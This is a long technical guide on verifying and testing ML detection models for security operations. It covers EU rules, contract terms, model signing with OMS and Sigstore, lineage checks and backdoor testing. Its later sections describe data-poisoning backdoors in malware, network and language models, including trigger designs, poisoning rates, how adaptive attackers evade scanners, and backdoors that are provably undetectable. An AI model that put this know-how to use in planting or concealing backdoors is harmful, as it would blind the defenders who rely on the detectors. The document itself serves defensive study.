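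The European Union puts intrusion detection and prevention systems in class II, so an independent body must assess them. Classification depends on a product's core function, so merely containing an intrusion-detection system does not put a product in class II. Antivirus software and SIEM systems are in class I, according to the European Commission's *Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025). Makers of class I products can do the assessment themselves if they fully follow the relevant harmonised standards. A language model that ranks alerts could therefore face different checks depending on whether its vendor sells it inside a SIEM system or an intrusion-detection product.

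Under the Act as adopted, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and the main duties, including assessment, begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. This documentation is for the authorities, and the Act gives customers no general right to see it. The SBOM requirement concerns software components, so a vendor could meet it without describing its training data or its models' lineage.

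Several kinds of model fall partly or wholly outside the Act. It does not cover a detector that a company builds only for its own use, because nobody places it on the market. A research group that posts a free model and earns nothing from it generally has no manufacturer's duties, but a vendor that puts the model into a product is responsible for the security of the whole product. Remote processing counts as part of a product if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The Act would therefore cover a vendor's own cloud model that scores files for its endpoint agent, but probably not a general-purpose hosted model that the vendor rents, because the model's provider developed it outside the vendor's responsibility.

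The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An intrusion detector at a power company is therefore not high-risk merely because it protects the power supply. However, a recital only guides how courts read a law, and this one doesn't exempt security tools from the other high-risk categories. A product that scores employees' behaviour to find insider threats could still be high-risk if the employer also uses it to evaluate their work.

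The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the G7 elements could help organisations meet some obligations under the AI Act. This is a minor benefit for most detection models, because the Act's high-risk rules will rarely apply to them.

### Models sealed inside a commercial product

A buyer who wants to know more than the law requires has to ask for it in the contract. The European Union explicitly lets any organisation set stricter requirements than the Cyber Resilience Act for the products it buys. For a product with a detection model inside, the contract could require:

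- a bill of materials with each release, giving the model a version and date separate from the product's
- notice of any change to the model, feature code or default threshold
- the name of every outside provider whose models receive the buyer's data
- the end date of the training data, and the date and results of the latest test, with recall at a stated false-positive rate
- the parent model, or a statement that the vendor is withholding it
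- the right to delay an update or return to the previous version
- prompt notice of security incidents, and a right to audit

Vendors may refuse some of these requests because training data and feature design are expensive to produce and distinguish one product from another, and because the data may include customers' files that the vendor has promised to keep confidential. Disclosure can also help attackers, because a detector is easier to evade if they know its features and threshold.

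The risk of helping attackers justifies keeping thresholds, features and blind spots secret, but it hardly justifies withholding version numbers, update times and digests, which are almost no help in avoiding detection. Naming the parent model is riskier, because an attacker could practise against a public parent and hope that the same tricks work on the product. A vendor could reduce this risk by naming the parent only under a confidentiality agreement or to an independent assessor. Secrecy may also mostly delay attackers rather than stop them, because they can often buy the product and test their malware against it.

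CISA says an SBOM's author should state whether each missing item is unknown or withheld. Recipients should also be able to ask about security-related information the author has removed, and they may treat the SBOM as incomplete if essential details are missing. For a detection model, "unknown" can be more worrying than "withheld". A vendor that withholds the parent model's name can still act if someone finds a backdoor in that model, but a vendor that doesn't know the parent cannot tell whether its product is affected.

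Even without the vendor's help, a SOC can record the product version, the time of each update and the digests of the installed files. Even if the files are encrypted, a changed digest shows that something in the package changed, though not whether it was the model. The SOC can also record the outside addresses the product contacts and the settings the SOC has chosen, such as the sensitivity level and any excluded folders or machines. It should also keep the vendor's answers to its questions, including any refusals to answer.

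The SOC can also measure performance by running the same seeded test attacks (harmless replays of known attacks through the live system) after every update. Suppose a vendor's flow classifier flags 46 of 50 attacks in May and 38 of the same 50 in June, the day after an update, with the SOC's own settings unchanged. The SOC would know when the detections stopped and which eight or more attacks the classifier no longer flags, and it could ask the vendor to explain the misses, even without knowing what had changed inside the product.

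## Checking that the installed model is the one its maker released

The SOC can check its installed copy of flow-classifier 3.2 at any time against the digests in its own record. For a model from outside, the SOC needs the maker's digests to compare against. A plain list of them isn't enough, because an attacker who can replace a model file in a repository can usually replace the list beside it too. Model signing adds a cryptographic signature to the digests, and an attacker can't forge that signature without the maker's secret key.

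The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a common format for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as suitable for models of any file format or size, so it works for a decision-tree malware classifier as well as for a language model.

### Signing and verifying, step by step

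The maker creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

1. The maker's signing tool computes a digest of every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key.
4. The maker publishes the manifest and signature together in one small file beside the model.
5. The user's tool checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the expected signer, then recomputes the digests and compares them with the manifest.

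In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, recommends one signed manifest for the whole model. If each file had its own signature, an attacker could combine genuine weights from one release with a genuine threshold file from another.

Suppose an intruder changes 0.80 to 0.90 in the flow classifier's threshold file. This alters one byte, and the accounts department's night-time transfer, which scored 0.83, no longer raises an alert. The table shows what verification finds as the intruder tries harder to hide the change.

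| What the intruder does | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Changes only the threshold file | The signature is valid, but the file's digest does not match the manifest, so verification fails |
| Also writes the new digest into the manifest | The signature no longer fits the manifest, so verification fails |
| Also signs the new manifest with another key | Everything matches except the signer, so verification fails only if the SOC specified whom to expect |
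| Deletes the signature | There is nothing to check, so the model loads unless the SOC's system refuses unsigned models |

An engineer who raises the threshold for a good reason will make the check fail, just as the intruder would. A SOC that adjusts a downloaded model should therefore leave the maker's folder unchanged and keep its own settings in a second folder, which it signs itself.

The checking tool can also be faulty. Sigstore's *Releases*, the change history of the main OMS tool, describes a bug in version 1.0 that made the command-line program report success even when verification had failed. Version 1.0.1 fixed it. A SOC can catch such faults by occasionally running the check on a deliberately altered copy of the model.

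### Long-lived keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets the maker choose how to sign. A long-lived key is the simplest option and works without an internet connection, but anyone who steals it can sign malicious models that users will accept until they learn to reject that key. Users also need a trustworthy way to get the public key. A certificate makes this easier because users only need to trust the certificate authority, which vouches that the key belongs to a named organisation, but the maker must still protect a private key.

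Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. Before signing, a person or automated process proves its identity through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties this identity to a new key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signature and certificate also go into a transparency log, a public list that anyone can check and nobody can remove an entry from unnoticed. Users can still verify the model after the certificate expires, because the log entry is evidence that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

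The log also helps makers find misuse of their identity. If someone at a vendor secretly signs an altered model in the company's name, the log entry is public. Someone has to check the log to notice it, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity. Google claims that the log also guarantees every user the same model, which seems too strong because a maker could sign a special version for one customer. The log would contain both signatures but would not stop the customer from installing the special version.

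Google recommends Sigstore as the default, and it is a good choice for publicly released models. If a SOC signs its own detectors and does not want to publish who signed them and when, it can use the company's existing certificates or run a private copy of Sigstore. Kliukovkin (2026) notes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that networks with no outside connection also need keys or certificates.

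### What a build attestation adds

A signature on the manifest shows who released the files but not how they were made. A build attestation is a separate signed statement describing how an artefact was built. The usual format comes from two open projects, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). The in-toto project defines the general structure, in which a statement identifies its subject by digest and makes a claim about it. SLSA is a set of guidelines that uses this structure to record a build.

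For the flow classifier, the attestation's subject would be the digests of version 3.2. The attestation would name the training server as the builder, give the training settings, and list the inputs by digest, including the parent model netflow-base 1.4, both sets of training data and the libraries. Much of this overlaps with a bill of materials, but the attestation describes one particular training run, and the system that carried out the run can sign it automatically. The SOC could then refuse any model that came from an engineer's laptop instead of the approved server.

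An accurate attestation can still describe a bad model. If an attacker had planted examples in the training data, the attestation would correctly give the digest of the poisoned data. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating such statements as automatic proof that a system is safe or meets its requirements.

Attestations may also arrive after the release, for example when a laboratory scans or tests the model. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal to the OMS tool's developers, ralphbean argues that the model's signature should not cover attestations, because each new one would break the signature. But someone could then delete an unwelcome attestation and the model would still verify, so a SOC that relies on an attestation has to set its system to reject models that lack it.

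### Levels of assurance and who signs today

CoSAI sets out three levels of maturity in signing. The right-hand column applies them to the flow classifier.

| Level | What the maker signs | What the SOC could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artefact integrity | The finished files | Nobody has changed version 3.2 since its maker signed it |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | The files and their links to earlier models | Version 3.2 derives from the signed netflow-base 1.4 |
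| 3. Structured attestations and policy | Detailed claims about training, tests and compliance | Version 3.2 has a signed test result with recall of at least 90%, so the system may install it |

Signatures at the third level make claims easier to attribute but no more likely to be true. CoSAI acknowledges this, saying that users decide whose claims to trust and trust a signer less after a false claim. The OMS tool mainly supports the first level so far. Its developers plan to add model cards to the signed content and run a separate project for SLSA attestations.

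NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA released that copy, but users have to rely on NVIDIA for assurance that the model came from Meta. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental.

Figures for adoption elsewhere are old and cover signed commits (signed records of individual changes), which are a slightly different measure. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found them in 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. Those signatures were hard to check independently because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). OMS did not exist then, and the share has probably risen since,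 but there seems to be no recent count. Few users may be checking the signatures that do exist. Kliukovkin, who contributes to the model-serving platform KServe, wrote in July 2026 that verifying models when a server downloads them was still manual.

### Quantised copies and the limits of rebuilding

Language models are often distributed in compressed form. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, so that a triage model can run on a cheaper machine. If a SOC installs a 4-bit copy of a signed 16-bit model, the copy fails verification against the maker's signature, even if whoever compressed it was honest, because nearly all of the weights file is different. Converting a model from pickle to safetensors also makes it fail verification.

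Whoever made the copy can sign it, and on public repositories this is usually someone other than the model's maker. But that signature doesn't show that the copy came from the signed original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, recommend a signed record of derivation, which would contain:

- the digest of the original weights
- the recipe, meaning how many bits each part of the model gets
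- the calibration file, which shows which weights matter most
- the software and hardware environment
- the tokenizer, templates and other files besides the weights

Anyone could then repeat the compression and compare the result with the published copy.

Ordinary software can often be checked by rebuilding it. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which more than 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system were byte-for-byte identical when rebuilt. Quantised models are far harder to rebuild exactly. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own machines. The original weights and any calibration file were available for up to 148, but none of the 198 recorded the full build environment, which is also needed to repeat the compression.

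The environment matters because of rounding. Some builds of the compression software multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each step. The difference is tiny, but it can change the scale the software picks for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers.

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. They could not reproduce any of the four 4-bit files from the published details alone. After they added the exact recipe and the right compiler setting, the weights in seven of the eight files matched exactly on a standard PC processor. Publishers could therefore make many copies checkable by disclosing a little more, but they have to supply the calibration file itself. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, it differed very slightly, which changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

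A close match does not rule out tampering. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary rounding differences, and that their statistical test missed a targeted edit. The simplest course for a SOC is to verify the signed original, compress it in-house with a script it keeps, and sign the result together with a record of these steps. It should also test the compressed copy, because the maker's test results are for the original.

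Rebuilding is much less useful for checking a model's training than for checking software. Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, and graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run. Small rounding differences grow over many steps, so two honest runs on the same data can produce different weights. A decision-tree model trained with a fixed random seed on identical software may come out the same, but for most neural networks a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. Outsiders also rarely have the training data, so they have to rely on the builder's signed attestation.

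### When a valid signature misleads

A model can pass verification even if an intruder altered its files before the maker signed them. In arguing for signing, Google explicitly assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. NVIDIA signs just before publication, which leaves time for tampering between training and signing. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again on release, so that any change in between is visible.

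The attacker who published poisoned versions of LiteLLM bypassed the project's normal release process. If users had required a Sigstore signature from that process, those versions would probably have failed the check. But if the build system that ran the compromised Trivy had also been able to sign releases, the attacker might have obtained a genuine signature.

An attacker can also offer an old release in place of the current one, and its signature will still be valid because the maker did sign it. This is worse for a detection model than for most software, since a two-year-old malware classifier will miss malware that appeared later. Kliukovkin suggests checking the signed model name and version as well as the signer, and lists proof of freshness as an unsolved problem in his design for KServe. A SOC can largely avoid the problem by storing the digest of the version it approved and loading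 only a model that matches it.

Many systems verify a model only when they download it, so anyone who can write to the disk afterwards can change the files before the program loads them. In the KServe design, a server that restarts may reload its stored copy without checking it again. CoSAI therefore recommends verifying the model immediately before loading as well as after download. Making the folder read-only for the program that runs the model also helps.

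The time added by the extra check depends on the size of the files and when the digests are computed. In Kliukovkin's test with 140 GB of files, computing digests during the download added less than 0.1% to the time. Computing them afterwards lengthened the process from 37 to 57 minutes, because the machine had to read all the files from disk again. For 14 GB, the increase was 7%. Most network-flow and malware classifiers are far smaller, so a SOC has little reason not to check them at every start.

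A signature also doesn't cover files left out of its manifest. Arif and colleagues, who hid an attack in a model's wrapper and configuration, note that open repositories rarely sign such files because people treat them as editable code. By default, the OMS tool rejects a folder containing files that the manifest does not list, but version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore them, and makers can leave out chosen files when they sign. A security tool may also keep its feature code in a separate Python package and its threshold in a database, which a signature on the model's folder cannot cover. The SOC should compare the manifest with its own list of everything that affects a verdict.

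An easy mistake is to accept a valid signature without checking who made it. The attackers who copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have put a valid signature on their version using their own account. The documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing* tool says there is no sensible default for whose signature to accept, so users have to supply the expected key, certificate or identity. For a Sigstore identity, they have to specify both the signer's name and the provider that confirms it. IBM, for example, tells users to require the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's identity service. The SOC should get these details from the maker's website or contract, because an attacker who controls the repository can also rewrite the instructions on its page.

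### Lineage tests for unsigned models

If a model has no signature, the SOC can record its digests on arrival and detect later changes, but it can't confirm who made the model. Lineage testing gives a partial answer by comparing the model's weights with those of known models. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit, released in April 2026, tests whether two transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) share an origin.

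The kit works in two stages, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*. It begins with the configuration files and classes two models as related if their architectures are identical. If the configuration leaves doubt, the kit computes five signals from the weights:

- how the model's internal representations of words, called embeddings, lie in relation to each other
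- how large those embeddings are, which reflects how often words occurred in training
- the values in the small layers that keep numbers within a stable range
- how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- how closely the weights in matching layers agree, which for independently trained models is hardly at all

The kit combines these into a score from 0 to 1. It leaves out the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, because unrelated models often use the same one.

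Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related. At a threshold of 0.70, it classified 96.4% of the pairs correctly, with one false match (98.1% precision) and three missed relationships (94.6% recall). It recognised every fine-tuned or quantised descendant. The errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers. This is a good result, but the sample was small and Cisco chose the pairs.

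A match on architecture alone, at the first stage, is poor evidence that two models share an origin, because model families from different companies increasingly use the same building blocks and anyone can copy a configuration file. A SOC should also check the comparison of weights.

A supplier may also disguise a model deliberately. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, rewrote models' weights without changing the models' behaviour. Other methods of comparing weights then became less reliable or failed, while their own method gave the same scores as before. They did not test it against a supplier who knew the method and tried to defeat it. Heavy retraining can also make a model's origin harder to detect. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found clear drops in similarity for two weight-based methods on some fine-tuned models.

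Some tests need only a model's answers, so they work even when the SOC can't download the weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compared outputs across more than 600 models and identified derived ones with 90% to 95% precision and 80% to 90% recall. Cisco reported higher accuracy for its test, but on different models.

For a security team, the kit's main limit is that a match doesn't show that a model is unaltered. A copy of a well-known model with a planted backdoor would still be closely related to the original, so the kit would probably report a strong match. The SOC could use that match to work out which family's known flaws to look for. The kit also works only on transformers, so it can't examine a decision-tree malware classifier. Its database covers about 150 base models from 20 publishers, and a search won't find a parent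 from any other publisher.

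## Testing a detection model for planted behaviour

Neither a valid signature nor a lineage match rules out a backdoor, so the SOC also has to test how the model behaves. A backdoored detector classifies files or traffic as harmless when they contain the trigger. The accounts department's night-time transfer, which scored 0.83, might score 0.05 if the attacker sets one field of each packet to an unusual value. Ordinary test data rarely contain that value, so recall and the false-positive rate barely change.

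A backdoor takes more preparation than ordinary evasion, but one trigger may hide many different pieces of malware for as long as the model stays in use.

### Experiments on malware and network detectors

Antivirus companies train on public feeds in which existing antivirus engines label each file, so an attacker can submit files but can't choose their labels. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, studied an attacker who adds a pattern to harmless programs and submits them. The engines correctly label these programs harmless, and a classifier trained on them learns to associate the pattern with harmless software. The attacker later adds the same pattern to malware so that the classifier will label it harmless too. One classifier in the study was a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small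 decision trees. It was trained on 600,000 Windows programs.

A trigger that hides any malware leaves a large footprint in the model. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) reasoned that malware authors only need to hide their own malware. *Jigsaw Puzzle* therefore uses triggers that work only in combination with traits already shared by one malware family. The researchers attacked a small neural network that classifies Android apps, repeating the attack for ten families.

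Network detectors are harder to attack in this way because a trigger placed in the packets has to survive feature extraction, as *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) explains. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues used as the trigger a packet-header field that the sender controls. They trained a small neural network on about 1.9 million connection records from a simulated company network. The attacker in their experiment could also change labels, as someone might by uploading a doctored dataset to a public site.

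| Experiment | Poisoned share of training data | Attacks that pass with the trigger | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, boosted trees | 1% (6,000 files) | Over 97% | Accuracy changes by less than 0.1% on average |
| Yang and colleagues, neural network | 0.1% (about 100 apps) | 74% to 98% of the protected family | F1, which combines precision and recall, is 0.923 to 0.928, against 0.926 for a clean model |
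| Høyheim and colleagues, trigger in one feature | 1% | 95%, against 9% without the trigger | 99.3% accuracy, with no clean model for comparison |
| Høyheim and colleagues, trigger in two features | 1% | 100%, against 9% without the trigger | 99.4% accuracy, with no clean model for comparison |

The 97% for boosted trees assumes that the attacker can freely set any of the model's 2,351 features, which isn't possible in a working program. Severi and colleagues also built a tool that alters real Windows files and can control 17 features. With 1% of the data poisoned, the most effective of three triggers let 44% of malware through, but more than a third of the malware no longer worked properly after the change. Attacks limited to realistic changes also worked on other types of model. A random forest (another tree-based model) missed 79% of triggered malicious PDFs at 1.5% poisoning, and a linear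 classifier missed 57% of triggered Android malware at 2%.

Commercial classifiers may train on tens or hundreds of millions of files, so 1% would mean at least 100,000 submissions. The attack would be far easier if it needed a fixed number of files instead of a fixed share, but none of these three experiments shows which it needs.

### The 250-document result for language models

The evidence on this question is better for language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study mainly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models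 saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger, which an analyst would soon notice in a triage tool. The models were not trained to misjudge alerts, leak data or obey an attacker. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

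In another experiment, closer to what a SOC might do, they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The model's scores on standard tests barely changed. A SOC that fine-tunes a triage model on past alerts faces a similar risk, because attackers write parts of those alerts, such as file names and email subjects. Making a model dismiss a particular kind of alert could take quite a different number of examples.

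### Tests that work on any model

The table lists the tests available to a buyer, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | What the SOC needs | Works on decision trees? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an independent detector | A second detector and recent events | Yes |
| Trusted test data, including deliberate changes to some fields | Attacks the SOC staged and traffic it recorded | Yes |
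| Automated search for triggers | Usually the weights, and for some methods thousands of extra models | Mostly no |
| Inspection of internal activations | The weights, a specialist and often examples of the trigger | No |

A SOC that already has a second detector can run both on the same month of events and examine the events that only the second one flags. The comparison needs no labels. On a network with 10 million events a day, a second detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could produce about 10,000 disagreements a day, nearly all of them harmless. Analysts should therefore group the disagreements by shared values. A hundred connections with the same rare header value, for example, would deserve a closer look. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor that nobody used during that month.

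Comparing the model with a second detector can also fail if both learned from the same poisoned data. Severi and colleagues used a neural network to design a trigger, then poisoned the training data of a boosted-tree model with that trigger. The boosted-tree model's accuracy on triggered malware fell by about 82%. The second detector therefore needs different training data as well as a different type of model.

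A SOC can test the model on attacks it staged itself, which no outsider has influenced. This can show whether the model is generally poor or someone has crudely tampered with it, but it will probably miss a backdoor. If one attack in 10,000 carries the backdoor's trigger, a test with 400 attacks has a 4% chance of including one that does. Even then, the flow classifier already misses 20 of 400, so one more miss would not stand out.

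The SOC can learn more from the same 400 attacks by changing one field at a time and checking whether the detection rate falls sharply. Høyheim and colleagues confirmed their backdoor in a similar way. They inserted a suspected value into clean records, and recognition of attacks fell from 91% to 5%. Trying all 256 values of a one-byte header field on 400 attacks means scoring 102,400 records, which a small classifier can do quickly. Trying every valid pair of a highest and a lowest value means scoring about 13 million, which is still practical. But a trigger that uses 8 of 17 features, with ten plausible values for each, has over 2 trillion possible forms.

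This test can raise false alarms, because some changes make an attack harmless. For example, a transfer of zero bytes moves no data, so its score should fall. The SOC should start with fields that an attacker can change without stopping the attack from working and that should have little effect on the verdict.

### Searching for triggers in tabular models

Most automated methods were developed for neural networks that classify images. One of them, MNTD, trains thousands of small models, half with random backdoors, and then trains another classifier to tell the two groups apart. Yang and colleagues needed 4,608 models for this. They measured the results by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. MNTD scored 0.960 on a backdoor that protected all malware and 0.919 on the attack from Severi and colleagues,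 but never above 0.557 on backdoors that protected a single malware family.

Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small change that sends every input to the same class, also failed on these selective backdoors. So did STRIP, which mixes each input with others and looks for verdicts that stay unusually constant. When STRIP wrongly flagged 15% of clean inputs, it still missed about a third of ordinary triggers and at least 88% of the selective ones. That false-alarm rate would mean 1.5 million alerts a day on the example network.

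A team that trains its own detector can filter the training data instead, and this works for decision trees. Severi and colleagues used an isolation forest, an algorithm that picks out unusual examples, which removed all 6,000 poisoned files for two of the triggers, along with about 11,000 of the 300,000 harmless files. But when the trigger imitated combinations of features common in harmless software, the filter found only 204 of the 6,000. That trigger was harder to detect but less effective, letting 17% of malware past the boosted trees. The filter worked only after the researchers narrowed the data to the 32 most important features; with all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

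### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Microsoft released research in February 2026 on a scanner for language models whose weights the user holds. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three common signs of a backdoor:

- The model focuses on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
- When prompted with the special markers that normally frame a chat, the model tends to repeat parts of its poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger.
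- Part of the trigger, or a damaged copy, often works too.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text and picks out strings that may be triggers. It then ranks them by how strongly they show signs of planted behaviour. This doesn't require the trigger or the planted behaviour to be known in advance, and it involves no further training.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because the result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%.

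Even a modest false-alarm rate matters if backdoors are rare. Suppose that one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor and that the scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Fewer than 2% of the models it flags would have a backdoor. At 88% detection, a model that passes would still have about a 1 in 7,800 chance of having one. Other scanners may raise more false alarms. In its first trial, on three backdoored and five clean models, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) rated clean models as "suspicious", partly because rare and special tokens can behave differently from ordinary text.

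Microsoft warns that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same output. A trigger may also be something other than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's premise on a model triggered by an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to that trigger.

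Attackers can also adapt to a test they know about. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched the weights of two small language models without running them and found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The method found part of the trigger in none of 16 backdoors when the attacker changed the parts of the model that the test examined, and the change did not make the backdoors less effective. Published detection rates may therefore overstate how often a test would catch a skilled attacker who has read the same paper.

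### Inspecting internal activations

A neural network's activations are the values its internal units take for a given input. Høyheim and colleagues used them to calculate how much each feature contributed to each verdict, then grouped the records that the model had judged harmless. In the experiment with one triggered feature, the smaller group contained 3,233 records, all with the trigger value. After the team removed the weights that carried the trigger's effect, the model recognised 91% of triggered attacks, up from 5%, and its results on clean traffic barely changed.

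The method is promising for network detectors, but it needs data that contain the trigger, which the buyer of a finished model may not have. It can't distinguish a backdoor from a model that accidentally learned to rely too much on an odd feature, so an analyst has to decide which it is. The team tested it only on backdoors they had planted themselves, in one simulated dataset. It doesn't apply to decision trees, because they have no activations.

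Researchers have trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports AUC values above 0.99 in controlled models for probes that detect when planted behaviour is about to start, including some that did not use the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also reports near-perfect separation of triggered prompts from normal ones, but the researchers already knew the trigger.

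A probe may also measure the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with a trigger that switches its output from English to French. Language probes still classified the triggered text as English through most of the model's layers, because the trigger's signal took a form they did not measure.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

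Better tests would not remove the problem entirely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient test can detect. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible input.

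Their first result covers any classifier, including decision trees, but assumes the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A dishonest maker adds a check for a digital signature to the model. If tiny changes to an input encode a valid signature, the model gives the verdict the maker wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who found even one input on which the original and altered models differ would have forged a signature, which should be impossible without the secret key. This result applies to hosted models and sealed products, but someone who can read the model's files might notice the extra check.

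The second result assumes that the tester has all the weights and the training data. The maker trains the model as agreed but chooses the supposedly random starting numbers so that they hide a backdoor. Detecting the backdoor would require solving problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and random networks with one hidden layer. It does not cover boosted trees or the deep networks behind language models, and whether it extends to other training methods is an open question.

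Both results concern an attacker who controls how the model is made. Someone who can only submit files to a shared feed has less power. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a model can learn the rule for a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it too, and that poisoning cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models fit this argument. However, the argument concerns working out a trigger's rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists, and a defender may get enough examples only after an incident.

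Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three defences that do not depend on detecting the backdoor:

- The buyer could supply the random numbers and require proof that the maker followed the agreed training procedure. This costs the maker much more than ordinary training and only suits a maker who is just supplying computing power.
- The buyer could train the model further, but signature-based backdoors can be made to survive this.
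- The system could add random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger. This requires a limit on how much the attacker can change an input, and too much noise makes the model useless. It is also a poor fit for features such as port numbers, where a small change can give a completely different meaning.

A SOC can still catch an attack that uses the backdoor, despite the proofs. The attacker has to send a file or connection containing the trigger through the live system, and a second detector without the backdoor can flag it.

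### Deciding whether to admit a model

Since a model can pass every test and still have a backdoor, the SOC needs a rule that limits the damage. A sensible one is to admit a model only if its supplier alone could not hide an attack from the SOC. In practice:

1. Reject the model if its signature or digests fail verification, or if a test finds a value that switches off detections and the maker cannot explain it.
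2. If the tests find nothing, list who controlled the training data and the training run. Passing is more reassuring about outsiders who submitted poisoned data than about a dishonest maker.
3. Check whether a detector of different origin covers the same attacks. If so, run both and raise an alert when either one flags an event.
4. If there is no such detector, use the model only to add alerts, and do not let it close or hide alerts from other tools.

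Suppose the new model has 95% recall and the second detector has 80%. If attackers use a backdoor that makes the new model miss their attacks, a SOC that acts on an alert from either detector would still catch about 80% of them. If the SOC required both detectors to agree, it would catch none, because a backdoor in either model would be enough to hide an attack.

A second detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could add almost 10,000 false alerts a day on the example network. A stricter threshold with a rate of 0.02% would add at most about 2,000, but it would also lower recall. A SOC that can't handle that many alerts could run the second detector only on its most important machines.

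Two products from different companies may not be independent, because they may use the same malware feed, start from the same parent model, share feature code or send events to the same hosted model. The bill of materials and the vendor's answers can help the SOC check for these overlaps. Hand-written signatures are a useful second detector because poisoned training data cannot alter them, although they miss many new attacks.

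The same rule should apply to a triage language model. The model can rank and summarise alerts, but a fixed rule outside it should send the most serious ones to an analyst, whatever score the model gives them. Checking a random 1% of the alerts the model dismisses is a weak substitute, because it has only a 1% chance of catching any one wrongly dismissed alert.

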